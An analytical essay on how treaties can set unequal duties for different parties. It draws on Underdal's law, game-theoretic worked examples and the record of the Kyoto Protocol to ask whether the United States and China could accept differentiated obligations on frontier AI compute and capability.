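# Differentiated obligations in treaties, and whether the United States and China could accept unequal duties on frontier AI

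## Why one standard for all tends to be low, and how treaty duties can differ

Differentiated obligations are treaty duties that differ between parties in amount, timing, kind, payment or inspection. They are common in environmental law and also occur in arms control. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 put binding emission limits on most industrialised countries and none on developing ones. The naval treaties between the world wars allowed the great powers fleets of different sizes. The alternative is a uniform floor, one standard that binds every party and is set no higher than the least willing party will accept.

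The choice between uniform and differentiated duties arises for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of AI rules outside the leading countries, counts only two jurisdictions with frontier developers. It treats France and Canada as boundary cases because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models there, but with too little computing power to count as frontier developers. A treaty on frontier AI would need both the United States and China, and they would enter it from unequal positions because the United States currently leads and China follows.

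Developers use computing power, or compute, to train and run AI models. Engineers measure the arithmetic in a training run in FLOP (floating-point operations) and usually count a country's stock of compute in chips. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), an article on AI and international law, cites American export controls on advanced chips as proof that Washington can restrict others' access to what frontier development requires. It also stresses that private firms decide what gets built, how fast and with what safeguards. A treaty duty on the United States or China would therefore largely be a duty to control its own companies.

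### The law of the least ambitious program

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, because no higher authority can impose one on them. In 1980 the political scientist Arild Underdal derived from this what he called the law of the least ambitious program. As Hovi and Sprinz (2006) describe it in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, the law applies when an arrangement needs the agreement of all significant parties and they judge it purely on its own merits. The parties will then do no more together than the least willing of them accepts.

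The first condition, that all significant parties must agree, gives each of them a veto. Underdal later narrowed this to pivotal parties, those without which the agreement cannot go ahead. Even a superpower may not be pivotal. The Kyoto Protocol, for example, entered into force after the United States had repudiated it. The second condition, that a measure is judged on its own merits, means that nobody offers a side payment (money, technology, market access or another benefit in return for accepting a duty) or applies pressure from outside the issue. Underdal also assumed that governments weigh the expected consequences for themselves and are indifferent to what others gain, which is doubtful for two military rivals.

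Suppose that three states, A, B and C, share a lake, and each discharges 100 tonnes of waste into it a year. They negotiate a single percentage cut that would apply to all three. A would accept any common cut up to 50 percent, B up to 30 percent and C up to 10 percent. Each would prefer no treaty to a larger cut. A and B would accept a 30 percent cut, but C would not, so that proposal fails. At 10 percent all three sign, and the lake receives 30 tonnes less waste a year, compared with 90 tonnes less under a common cut of 30 percent.

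A and B could offer to pay for C's extra cuts, and C might then sign at 30 percent, but the parties would no longer be judging the measure on its merits. Pressure can also move a reluctant state. When the European Community negotiated limits on pollution from large power plants in the 1980s, Britain was the least ambitious member. Hovi and Sprinz recount that the other governments compensated Britain's allies until Britain stood alone, and it gave way even though the decision required unanimity.

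### Where the law fails

Hovi and Sprinz accept that the law's logic is present in many negotiations, but they find four limits to it.

Some bodies decide by majority. The International Whaling Commission can amend its main schedule of rules with three-quarters of the votes cast, so a reluctant minority has no veto. Majority voting is less common than the formal rules suggest. In a database of environmental regimes, unanimity or consensus accounted for 47 percent of the formal decision rules but 79 percent of the rules governments followed in practice.

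Underdal's law also assumes that if talks fail, each state decides for itself. But often an existing agreement stays in force, and the veto then protects the states that prefer it. Any permanent member of the United Nations Security Council could have blocked the economic sanctions on Iraq in 1990, but once they were in place, any one of the five could keep them there by vetoing their removal.

So unanimity does not always lead to the low option. In 1996 and 1997 Britain led a group of governments that wanted to limit the powers of the European Court of Justice. Their proposals would have reduced existing cooperation, and they failed because a treaty change required unanimous support. Unanimity can also limit how far a rule is weakened when every member wants to loosen it. If one member wants to loosen it only slightly, that member can veto larger changes, and the others accept the small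 one as better than no change.

The order of voting can also decide the outcome. Suppose states A and B both prefer either of two reforms to the status quo, but A favours the ambitious one and B the modest one. If the ambitious reform comes up first, B vetoes it, knowing that A will then accept the modest one. If the modest reform comes up first, A can veto it, knowing that B will then accept the ambitious one.

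None of this helps a first treaty between two states much. Neither can outvote the other, and if the talks collapse each sets its own policy, much as Underdal assumed. The second limit would matter more once a treaty was in force, because the more cautious government could then block attempts to weaken it, provided that the consequences of leaving were serious enough to keep the other government in.

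### The same duty for everyone is a further assumption

Underdal's law applies to agreements in general, whether or not all parties owe the same thing. It requires that the least willing pivotal party find the whole arrangement acceptable. In the lake example, C's ceiling of 10 percent holds A and B to 10 percent because the negotiators proposed a single figure for all three. If they can set a separate figure for each party, C's ceiling limits only C, and whether A and B will go further depends on what they get in return.

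Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, uses a formal model to show that a treaty with more members must ask less of each only if all members have to adopt an identical policy. Political scientists had commonly held that this trade-off applied to treaties in general, since every reluctant newcomer pulls the standard down. In Gilligan's numerical example, four states would each choose a pollution level of 1 without a treaty, and a fifth would choose 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among the first four lowers the world total to about 3.5. A treaty that includes the fifth state on easier terms lowers it to about 2.2. The fifth state cuts its pollution by only a third, while three of the others cut theirs by almost nine-tenths. They accept this because they benefit considerably from the fifth state's cut.

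As Gilligan acknowledges, the model has the convenient feature that any invited state can stop the treaty by refusing, so no state can decline and still enjoy the others' cuts. But in the example, the fifth state would be better off outside a treaty among the other four.

Treaties often require every member to cut emissions by the same percentage from a base year. The European sulphur protocol of 1985, for instance, required cuts of at least 30 percent from 1980 levels by 1993. Early in the climate talks, the economist Michael Hoel argued in *Efficient International Agreements for Reducing Emissions of CO2* (1991) that this formula can also make it hard to get enough countries to join, because it can distribute costs very differently from benefits.

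There is also good experimental evidence that a common standard can increase cooperation. In *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation* (Schmidt and Ockenfels, 2021), groups of four people negotiated over contributions to a shared project. The players differed in wealth and in how much they gained from the project. Some groups made individual pledges, some tried to agree on a tailored contribution for each player, and some proposed a common minimum, with the lowest proposal binding everyone who took part. Where agreements were enforceable, contributions reached 83 percent of the best possible level under the common minimum, compared with 45 percent under individual pledges and 48 percent under tailored contributions.

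The lowest proposal produced the most cooperation, but given the players' incentives, I don't think this refutes the worry about uniform floors.

In groups of at least three, even the player who gained least from the project did better under a high common minimum, so nobody had a reason to propose a low one, unlike State C in the lake example. Tailored bargaining did badly because groups agreed in only 43 percent of attempts, a rate that hardly varied with the number of negotiators. When they did agree, their commitments averaged 87 percent of the efficient level. Schmidt and Ockenfels warn that among 192 countries some will be unwilling, and that a lowest-common-denominator rule would then impede cooperation. Unequal duties can stop a reluctant party from holding down everyone else's commitments, but they also give negotiators more to disagree about.

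### Ways in which duties can differ

Rajamani (2013), in *Differential Treatment in International Environmental Law*, sorts the variations that environmental treaties use. With inspection added from arms control, there are six:

- Amount: one party accepts a stricter limit than another.
- Date: all parties accept the same limit, but some have longer to reach it.
- Kind of duty: one party owes a result, such as a target with a deadline, while another owes an effort, such as adopting a policy.
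- Payment: some parties provide money, technology or training, and others receive it.
- Inspection: some parties report more often or open more sites to inspectors, as states without nuclear weapons do under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.
- Legal force: a commitment binds one party and is voluntary for another, or a breach brings a milder response.

A treaty can combine several of these. It must also settle who owes what. Rajamani distinguishes treaties that define classes of country by objective criteria from those that list the members of each class. Parties can also choose their own commitments.

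Treaties that set different duties for different parties have a mixed record. Castro (2013), in *Regime design and cooperation*, compared 23 environmental regimes using a database of expert-coded rules and results. Agreements whose central obligations differed between parties took about 6.6 years less to ratify, other things being equal. Having separate categories of party raised the likelihood of compliance by 24 percent on average. But the share of relevant states that joined was not significantly higher, and there was weak evidence that differentiated agreements did less to solve the problem they addressed. Castro attributes this to lighter duties, which weaken the treaty and give the states that have them a reason to lobby to keep them. The samples were small (66 to 88 observations in the compliance tests), so these figures are at best a rough guide.

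### Equal on paper and equal in burden

A rule can impose the same duty on everyone and still burden one party far more than another. Magraw (1989), in *Existing Legal Treatment of Developing Countries*, distinguishes three types of rule. An absolute norm requires the same of every state regardless of circumstances, like the duty to give immediate notice of a nuclear accident that threatens other countries. A contextual norm has the same wording for every state, but its application varies with circumstances. For example, the World Heritage Convention requires each state to protect its heritage "to the utmost of its resources", which demands more of a rich state than of a poor one. A differential norm sets different standards in the text itself, as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did by giving developing countries more time to comply.

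Equal limits on compute can impose very unequal burdens. Imagine a treaty that lets each of two states add one million advanced chips a year. A state that would otherwise have added three million gives up two million, while a state that export controls already limit to half a million gives up nothing. If the treaty instead required each state to halve its planned additions, the limits would be 1.5 million and 250,000. Both would give up the same proportion, but the leading state could add more chips and would keep its lead. Each government could therefore describe the rule it prefers as the equal one.

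Under the climate law principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, states can share a duty and owe different things under it. In a July 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice tied this principle to an equitable distribution of burdens, taking into account past and current emissions, capabilities and national circumstances. Rajamani (2026), in *Untangling the Gordian knot*, notes that the Court left the principle's legal status vague. The idea may also extend beyond the environment, as Stone (2004) counts peace, public health and terrorism among the common risks to which it could apply.

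Whether a government accepts a treaty with unequal duties may depend on the treaty's perceived legitimacy. This is the belief among governments, legislatures and publics that the treaty is fair enough to deserve compliance, whether or not it suits them. Okereke (2008), in *Equity Norms in Global Environmental Politics*, follows the lawyer Thomas Franck in defining legitimacy by its effect, as the capacity of rules to influence what states do. A rule can have this effect without being seen as fair, since a state may obey it for fear of retaliation. Equal numbers are easier to defend as fair because a legislature can check them at a glance. To show that unequal numbers impose equal burdens, a government needs estimates of what each side would have done without the treaty, and the other side can dispute those estimates.

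## When unequal duties achieve more than equal ones: a worked model

Two states that care unequally about a shared danger can often do more about it under different duties than under a common one. An example with invented numbers shows why, and what payments can add. Suppose states A and B can each put effort into reducing a danger, for instance by cutting pollution or giving up a risky activity. Each unit of effort, whoever makes it, is worth 6 to A and 2 to B. An effort of q costs the state making it q²/2, so each additional unit costs more than the last, and at level q a small increase costs about q per unit.

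Without a treaty, each state adds effort until the next unit costs as much as that state gains from it. A stops at 6 and B at 2, for a total of 8. A's payoff is 6 × 8 − 6²/2 = 30, and B's is 2 × 8 − 2²/2 = 14. Both stop too early because neither counts the benefit to the other. If B went from 2 to 3, the extra unit would cost B 2.5 but benefit the two states by a combined 8.

A state will sign a treaty only if it is at least as well off with the treaty as without it. Economists call this the participation condition. In this model, A must receive at least 30 and B at least 14.

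### One standard for both

Suppose the treaty requires the same effort q from each state. Total effort is then 2q, and B's payoff is 4q − q²/2. B's payoff peaks at 8, when q is 4, so it never reaches the 14 that B gets without a treaty. At that peak, total effort is 8, the same as without a treaty, but B is doing twice as much as before and A is doing less.

Setting a common minimum that A is free to exceed doesn't help either. If the minimum is 3, A stays at 6 and B's payoff falls from 14 to 13.5. B will accept no minimum above 2, the level it would choose anyway. This is an extreme case of Underdal's law, because the only common minimum both will sign changes nothing.

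The trouble comes from the difference between the two states. If each gained 4 per unit, each would do 4 without a treaty and receive 24. A uniform standard would then work very well, because a common duty of 8 would raise both payoffs to 32.

### Different duties, with and without payment

If the treaty requires 8 from A and 4 from B, the total rises to 12, A's payoff to 40 and B's to 16, so both sign. Doubling its effort lowers B's payoff by 6, but the larger total raises it by 8.

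B can still veto its own duty, and with A at 8 it will accept no more than about 4.8. A can raise that ceiling by doing more itself, because each unit A adds is worth 2 to B. If A goes to 10, B will accept 6, and the total reaches 16.

A can also pay B in money. The joint payoff is highest when both states do 8, because at that level one more unit costs 8 and brings the two states a combined benefit of 8. Equal duties of 8 give A a payoff of 64 and B a payoff of 0, so B refuses unless A pays it at least 14. A would prefer no treaty if it had to pay more than 34. The table compares these arrangements.

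| Arrangement | A's effort | B's effort | Total effort | A's payoff | B's payoff | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 6 | 2 | 8 | 30 | 14 | 44 |
| Equal duties of 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 40 | 8 | 48 |
| Duties of 8 and 4 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 40 | 16 | 56 |
| Duties of 10 and 6 | 10 | 6 | 16 | 46 | 14 | 60 |
| Equal duties of 8, no payment | 8 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 0 | 64 |
| Equal duties of 8, A pays B 24 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 40 | 24 | 64 |

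Unequal duties and side payments are therefore partial substitutes. The best possible treaty improves on no treaty by 20, and duties of 10 and 6 achieve 16 of that without side payments. The remaining 4 is lost because A does work that B could do at lower cost. A's tenth unit costs it 9.5, while a seventh unit would cost B only 6.5. A government whose legislature would never vote money for a rival may find that loss acceptable.

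Equal duties are best in this example only because the two states have the same costs. If B's effort cost q² instead, the best joint duties would be 8 for A and 4 for B. B's net benefit would then be 8, compared with 13 without a treaty, so A would have to pay B at least 5. A treaty may therefore need unequal duties to keep costs down and a payment to make those duties acceptable.

InDivEU's *When and how to use differentiated integration?*, a manual on when European Union members should take on different obligations, makes a similar distinction. It recommends a common rule with compensation for the losers where the rule benefits the group as a whole but leaves some members worse off, and different rules where needs or capacities differ fundamentally, as in fisheries or monetary policy. It also observes that a reluctant government may drop its veto once the others exempt it from a measure.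 But the exempted state then contributes no effort, which in the example would be a loss.

### Signing and complying

The participation condition determines whether a state signs, but a state that signs may still gain by breaking the treaty. Under duties of 8 and 4, either state would temporarily do better by returning to its old level while the other complied. B would receive 18 instead of 16, and A would receive 42 instead of 40.

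If the treaty then collapsed permanently, B's payoff would fall back to 14. B would have gained 2 once and lost 2 in every later period. Cheating therefore benefits B only if it values a payoff less than half as much as the same payoff one period earlier.

Duties of 10 and 6 are much less stable. They leave B with exactly 14, the least it would sign for, so B has no reason to comply. It would lose nothing if the treaty collapsed, and until then it would get 22 by going back to 2.

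Gilligan builds this problem into his model of treaty bargaining. The state that drafts the treaty must offer every other member enough both to make it sign and to keep it from cheating. If a member cheats, the others punish it by returning to their old policies for a set number of periods. This also hurts the members doing the punishing, because a state cannot restrict its extra pollution to the member that cheated.

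Money can be easier to tie to compliance. Suppose both sides have duties of 8, and A pays B only after checking B's work. If B cheated, it would receive 18 and no payment, so any payment above 18 immediately makes compliance the better choice. A would then be tempted to keep the money once B had done the work, so B would want some protection.

### Bargaining over different duties

The example assumes that both governments know all the numbers. In practice, B knows its own gains and costs better than A does and has an incentive to exaggerate what it needs. Any payment between 14 and 34 would satisfy both participation conditions, leaving the two governments to bargain over a range of 20.

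*Harmonization and Side Payments in Political Cooperation* (Harstad 2007) models two countries that bargain with private information of this kind. Different policies and side payments let an agreement fit local conditions better, but they also create conflict between the countries, which delays agreement. Under some conditions, requiring a uniform policy or ruling out side payments is more efficient. Schmidt and Ockenfels' experiment is consistent with this, since their groups often failed to agree on tailored contributions.

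Further experimental evidence supports a common minimum. In *Collective minimum contributions to counteract the ratchet effect*, Alt, Gallier and colleagues (2022) tested the Paris Agreement's rule that national commitments may not shrink over time. The rule harmed cooperation, but adding a binding minimum for everyone, based on the lowest common denominator, improved the results.

Thompson and Verdier argue in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that offering every state the same agreement wastes incentives, because states differ in how burdensome they find compliance. Separate agreements avoid this waste but multiply the work of negotiating. That drawback is less of a worry between two states, which have only one agreement to negotiate, so the main danger for them is the delay that Harstad describes.

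### When the lowest effort decides

So far the benefit has depended on the sum of what the two states do. Economists call such a benefit an additive good. Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007), a book on cross-border public goods, uses the term "aggregate efforts". Anomaly (2009), reviewing the book, gives slowing climate change and protecting the ozone layer as examples. These need many countries but not all of them, since the emissions of a country like Monaco are too small to matter.

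A weakest-link good depends instead on whoever does least. Polio eradication is Barrett's standard case, because the disease can spread again from any country where it survives. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compares such goods to a chain in which each person is responsible for one link.

If the gains and costs stay the same but the benefit depends on the lower of the two efforts, B chooses its preferred level of 2. A would prefer 6, but any effort above 2 now adds no benefit, so A also stops at 2. A's payoff is 6 × 2 − 2 = 10, and B's is 2 × 2 − 2 = 2.

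The best joint level is 4 each. That would give A 16 and B nothing, so B needs a payment of at least 2 to agree, and A will pay up to 6. Unequal duties cannot replace this payment. If A promised 8 and B promised 4, the benefit would be the same as at 4 each, and A would be 24 worse off. In the additive case A could compensate B by doing more itself, but here A's extra effort doesn't benefit B.

Caparrós and Finus (2016) prove a general version of this result in *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*. If states prefer different levels and cannot make payments, any coalition that raises the level above the no-treaty level is unstable, because it must include the state with the lowest preferred level, and that state is worse off as a member. If members can share the gains through payments, at least one stable coalition achieves a higher level and makes everyone better off.

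States with identical interests need no payments. If A and B each gained 4 per unit, both would choose 4, which is the best joint level. This fits Hirshleifer's finding that states fall less far short of the best joint level with weakest-link goods than with additive ones. In laboratory experiments, Harrison and Hirshleifer (*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, 1989) also found that people were least inclined to leave the work to others when the lowest contribution set the result.

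A treaty may still be useful before any money is paid. Neither state gains by doing more than the other, so both can get stuck at a level of 1, or even zero, although both would prefer 2. Caparrós and Finus assume that states settle on the highest level all of them will accept. Between governments that distrust each other, reaching that level may require a promise and a way to check it.

Help in kind can replace payments, as when one country pays for vaccines in another. If A supplied a technology that halved B's costs, B would choose a level of 4 without further payment. If A could do some of the work in B's place, their efforts would partly add up again. Caparrós and Finus make this point about in-kind transfers generally.

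Hirshleifer calls a good "best-shot" when only the largest effort counts. Barrett's example is a defence against an asteroid, which one capable country could build for everyone. In the running example, A would make an effort of 6 and B none, although the best joint result is for A to make an effort of 8. A would need a payment of at least 2 to make the extra effort, and B would be willing to pay up to 4. So B, the state that cares less, now pays A, the state that cares more.

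### Wide membership and deep commitments

When a treaty could include more than two states, its founders must also decide whom to invite. In 1998 the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued for starting with a small group. Gilligan illustrates their reasoning with eleven states that vote on a single limit for pollution. If all eleven take part and a simple majority decides, they adopt the limit that the sixth most committed state prefers. If only the five most committed take part, they adopt the limit that the third prefers, which is much stricter. The founders can then admit other states as those states become willing to accept strict limits.

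This reasoning assumes that all states face the same limit, an assumption that Gilligan's own model drops. When limits can differ, relaxing them for committed states does nothing to attract a reluctant state, because it would rather the others polluted less.

His model also explains why a reluctant newcomer can lead the existing members to promise more. Even a small cut by the newcomer benefits them all, so the treaty now gives them more than they need in order to sign. The state drafting the treaty can use this surplus to ask them for deeper cuts. Each member's deeper cuts benefit all the others, so the drafting state can ask for still more.

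The trade-off can remain for the state that drafts the treaty, though. Gilligan proves that the other members' commitments never weaken when a state joins, but the drafter may use part of the surplus to weaken its own. In his five-state example, the drafter pollutes 0.514 when the reluctant state joins the treaty and 0.465 when that state stays out. Drafting is an advantage even when all five states have identical interests, since the drafter then keeps about 49 percent of its original pollution and the others keep only 25 percent.

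Some treaties must set a single policy for all members, such as a currency union's money supply or a customs union's external tariff. When the European Community adopted a common tariff, some members had to raise their duties on frozen chicken, and the United States retaliated. Gilligan accepts that keeping reluctant states out of arrangements like these can produce deeper cooperation.

Studies of actual agreements give no simple answer on whether depth must be traded for participation. In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) call the dilemma too simple, because an agreement can be deep in several ways. In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argue that large groups with diverse preferences settle for shallower first agreements on trade, but expect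 this effect to fade in follow-up agreements. That gives some support to growth in stages, at least in trade, where members can withhold benefits from outsiders.

Starting a treaty with few members achieves much less for a weakest-link good, because a reluctant state's low effort sets the level of safety for everyone, whether or not that state has signed. Excluding it makes the treaty's promises stricter but does not increase safety.

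### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

These calculations assume that each state cares only about its own payoff. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that states don't think about security this way. In a passage that Lieshout quotes, Grieco writes that a state will turn down even large gains if it expects its partners to gain more. An advantage gained through a treaty today might become a military advantage later.

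The objection applies to duties of 8 and 4, from which A gains 10 and B only 2. Suppose that B subtracts from its own gain some fraction of the gap between A's gain and its own. The gap is 8, so B refuses the treaty if that fraction is more than a quarter.

The parties can answer this by dividing the gains differently. With equal duties of 8 and a payment of 24, each gains 10. With duties of 11 and 5 and no payment, each gains 5.5, so A can also close the gap by accepting a heavier duty. Both solutions require the two governments to agree on how much each gains, which rivals may find harder than agreeing on the duties.

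Robert Powell replied to Grieco in 1991 that concern about relative gains depends on circumstances. A state has reason to worry if its rival could use a gain against it, above all where expected losses from fighting are low enough to make war a real option. Otherwise, the state can concentrate on its own benefit. This is only mildly encouraging for AI. Two governments might share accident reports without much concern, but a treaty that narrowed one side's lead in militarily useful systems would raise the worry that Grieco describes.

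Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, finds that the problem shrinks when more than two states compete. He also finds that it matters much less if the situation is not already a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by cheating but both lose if both cheat. Neither finding helps much here, because the additive example is a prisoner's dilemma and a treaty between the United States and China has only two parties. Snidal agrees that relative gains impede cooperation in the two-party case.

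Even the weakest-link example, which is not a prisoner's dilemma when both states do 2, is less reassuring than Snidal's second finding suggests, because a state with little at stake could harm its rival while losing very little itself. If B dropped from 2 to 1, it would lose only 0.5, while A would lose 4.5 even after cutting its own effort to match.

### Which kind of good is restraint on frontier AI?

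Barrett devotes a separate chapter to mutual restraint, in which states agree on what they ought not to do. But the benefits of restraint can also depend on the total, on the least restrained party or mainly on one state. For frontier AI, which of these applies depends on where the danger comes from. A and B could each be either the United States or China, since either government could turn out to be the one that values restraint less.

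The danger may grow with the capability of the most advanced system in existence, in which case the leader's advance creates the risk. Suppose the leader could reach a capability of 10 next year, on some agreed scale, and the follower could reach 7. A treaty that held the leader to 8 would lower the frontier by 2 without requiring anything of the follower. If the treaty aimed for 5, however, the follower would have to stop there too, or it would reach 7 and become the new leader.

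Modest restraint would then bind only one state, and deeper restraint would be a weakest-link good. With a common ceiling of 5, the leader gives up 5 and the follower only 2, so the leader would probably want something in return. It would at least want assurance that the follower will not use the pause to overtake it, which a common ceiling provides if both sides can verify compliance.

Perhaps the risk comes instead from any developer that crosses some threshold of capability. The danger of each crossing then determines whether restraint is closer to an additive or a weakest-link good. If each of two developers above the threshold had an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined risk would be 19 percent. Stopping one of them would cut the risk by nearly half, to 10 percent. In that case, one state's restraint would be valuable on its own, and a treaty could reasonably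 ask more of one party than of the other.

If each developer's crossing carried a 90 percent risk, the combined risk would be 99 percent, and stopping one developer would only reduce it to 90 percent. Almost all the benefit would come from stopping both, so a treaty that let one party cross the threshold would be nearly worthless, however strict it was with the other. The parties could still owe different payments or accept different inspections, but they would need the same ceiling. People who disagree about how dangerous a crossing would be will therefore disagree about how unequal a treaty's duties can be.

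The spread of models is a different danger. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or a thief copies them, others can run the model without the developer's permission. If two developers hold equally dangerous models, good security at one achieves little if the other's model is easy to steal. Containment is then a weakest-link good, and it may also depend on states outside the treaty. If one developer's models are far more capable, its security matters more, and a stricter duty on its government makes sense.

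If one side's weaker security is the problem, the other government has a reason to help pay for improving it. Direct technical help would be awkward, since neither government would want its rival's engineers near its most valuable models. Money, or published security methods that each side could apply on its own, would be easier to accept.

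## Fixed lists of countries: the Kyoto Protocol and its replacement

The climate treaties of the 1990s listed by name the countries that owed emission limits and exempted the rest. The lists go back to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), which governments adopted in 1992. The preamble, in the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, notes that developed countries produced the largest share of past and current greenhouse gas emissions. Article 3 builds on this with the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities, and adds that developed countries should take the lead.

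The principle combines two reasons for asking more of a state: its contribution to the problem and its means. These often go together, but Russia in the 1990s had large past emissions and very little money.

Every party to the convention had to count its emissions and adopt a programme to limit them. The countries in Annex I also had to adopt policies aimed at returning their emissions to 1990 levels. Annex I listed the 24 countries that then belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, as well as the European Economic Community and 11 countries that were leaving communism. Annex II, a shorter list that left out the former communist countries, named the countries that had to help pay for action in developing countries. The convention set no level of income or emissions at which a country would join either list. A country could volunteer for Annex I duties, but the other parties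 could not add it to Annex I without its approval.

At their first conference, in Berlin in 1995, the parties decided that the Annex I duties were inadequate and opened talks on numerical limits with deadlines. Their decision, the Berlin Mandate, also ruled out any new commitments for countries outside Annex I, more than two years before the parties agreed on any national targets. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, had only delayed developing countries' limits.

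### How Kyoto set its targets

The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 listed national targets in its Annex B. Each target limited a country's average emissions in 2008–2012 to a percentage of its emissions in a base year, usually 1990. Together the targets amounted to a cut of about 5 percent. *Did the Kyoto Protocol fail?* (Grunewald and Martinez-Zarzoso, 2015) lists most of the individual figures. The European Union, then 15 members, accepted a cut of 8 percent, the United States 7 percent, and Japan and Canada 6 percent each. Russia, Ukraine and New Zealand had only to keep their emissions at the base-year level. Norway could increase its emissions by 1 percent, Australia by 8 percent and Iceland by 10 percent.

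Each target set a five-year emissions budget. A country that had emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and promised an 8 percent cut received permits for 460 million tonnes. If it emitted 480 million over the five years, it had to obtain permits for another 20 million tonnes.

*Ex-post evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol* (Morel and Shishlov, 2014) describes several ways a government could meet its target besides cutting emissions at home. It could buy spare permits from another Annex B country or invest in a project that reduced emissions there. It could also buy credits from projects in developing countries through the Clean Development Mechanism, which allowed a Chinese factory to earn money by cutting emissions even though China had no limit.

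Governments bargained over the targets without an agreed formula, and some later obtained special rules. Australia could count emissions from land clearing in its base year, which enlarged its budget by 31.6 percent of its base-year emissions. Iceland could leave certain large industrial plants out of its total, and it excluded 14 percent of its emissions this way. Morel and Shishlov find that such rules determined whether a few countries met their targets but made little difference to the combined total.

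### Burden sharing inside the European Union

The European Union divided its 8 percent cut among its members much more unequally than Annex B divided the overall cut among the industrialised countries.

| Member state | Change allowed from base year |
|---|---|
| Luxembourg | −28% |
| Denmark, Germany | −21% |
| Austria | −13% |
| United Kingdom | −12.5% |
| Belgium | −7.5% |
| Italy | −6.5% |
| Netherlands | −6% |
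| Finland, France | 0% |
| Sweden | +4% |
| Ireland | +13% |
| Spain | +15% |
| Greece | +25% |
| Portugal | +27% |

Portugal, Greece, Spain and Ireland were poorer than most other members and wanted room for their economies to grow. Germany could offer a deep cut partly because much of East Germany's heavy industry had closed after reunification. Britain was already replacing coal with gas in its power stations. The split therefore reflected the cost of cutting emissions as well as national wealth.

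Article 4 of the protocol allowed a group of countries to meet its targets jointly in this way. If the 15 members met their combined target, each member complied, even if it had exceeded its own figure. If the group failed, each member was responsible for its own figure. The European Commission (2001) proposed a decision that would write the national figures into Community law and oblige each government to take the measures needed to meet them.

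So governments can agree on very unequal duties and keep to them, at least in a group that shares a court and a budget and can trade concessions on many other issues. The United States and China share neither a court nor a budget.

### Why the United States stayed out

In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the United States Senate voted 95–0 for the Byrd–Hagel resolution. The resolution urged the government not to sign any agreement that set new limits for Annex I countries unless the agreement also set specific, scheduled commitments for developing countries in the same period. It also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution had no legal force, but a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, so the vote left Kyoto with almost no chance of ratification.

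The senators' wording covered commitments to "limit or reduce" emissions and did not require equal targets. A treaty that cut America's emissions and only slowed the growth of China's could have met the first condition, but the Berlin Mandate had already ruled out even that limit on China.

President Clinton's administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. In March 2001 President George W. Bush rejected it, objecting that it exempted China and India and would harm the economy.

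China's carbon dioxide emissions then grew from 3.57 billion tonnes in 1997 to 5.88 billion in 2005 and 11.47 billion in 2021, according to The National's *A quarter of a century on what did the Kyoto Protocol achieve* (2022). China overtook the United States as the largest emitter in 2006. According to Harvard's course notes *Kyoto protocol and Paris agreement*, world emissions in 2012 were 44 percent above their 1997 level, mainly because of growth in developing countries.

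Most of this growth came from China's industrialisation rather than the lack of a limit, since any limit China might have accepted in 1997 would have left a lot of room for industrial growth. But the figures made the exemption steadily harder to defend in Washington.

To enter into force, Kyoto needed 55 parties, including Annex I countries responsible for at least 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. Once the United States had left, the others could not reach 55 percent without Russia, which had produced about 17 percent. Russia used this position to win concessions. In 2001 the other parties almost doubled the credit it could claim for its managed forests. In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Putin promised to speed up ratification. The trade agreement helped persuade Russia to ratify that November,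 and the protocol took effect in February 2005.

### Compliance and the post-Soviet surplus

The 36 countries that took part in the Kyoto Protocol throughout 2008–2012 all formally complied with it, according to the final figures in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016). Canada, which had withdrawn by the end of the period, is not among them. Only nine of the 36 emitted more than their own targets allowed, including Japan, Spain, Austria and Norway. The excess was small, and all nine could cover it with permits, credits or the European Union's joint target. As a group, the 36 countries emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their targets allowed.

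Most of that surplus came from the collapse of communist economies. Russia, Ukraine and their neighbours had closed factories in the early 1990s, so their emissions were far below 1990 levels before anyone negotiated a target. Permits that match such earlier falls became known as hot air. Morel and Shishlov measured hot air as the drop in these countries' emissions between the base year and 1997, which was 2.2 billion tonnes a year. If the negotiators had taken this drop into account, the target for the 36 countries would have been a cut of 22.5 percent instead of 4 percent.

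The countries actually cut emissions by about 24 percent, so they would have met even that stricter target. But accounting rules for forests and land use improved the result by 0.4 billion tonnes a year. Without the hot air and the land-use rules, the group would have missed its target by about 0.2 billion tonnes a year. Credits from the Clean Development Mechanism, at 0.3 billion tonnes, could still have covered the gap.

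Negotiators in 1997 knew about the hot air and expected the United States to buy large amounts of it, which would have brought Russia money and made the American target cheaper to meet. Russia's lenient target was in effect a side payment that no government had to vote for as foreign aid. When the United States left, Russia lost its largest expected buyer. Even counting the United States and Canada, the industrialised countries together were already meeting their combined target when they adopted it, so the protocol required effort from some of them but very little from the group.

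Any treaty that measures duties from a past year can have this problem. If an AI treaty set each country's limit as a percentage of its computing stock in a base year, a government could get a generous allowance by choosing a year when its stock was unusually high.

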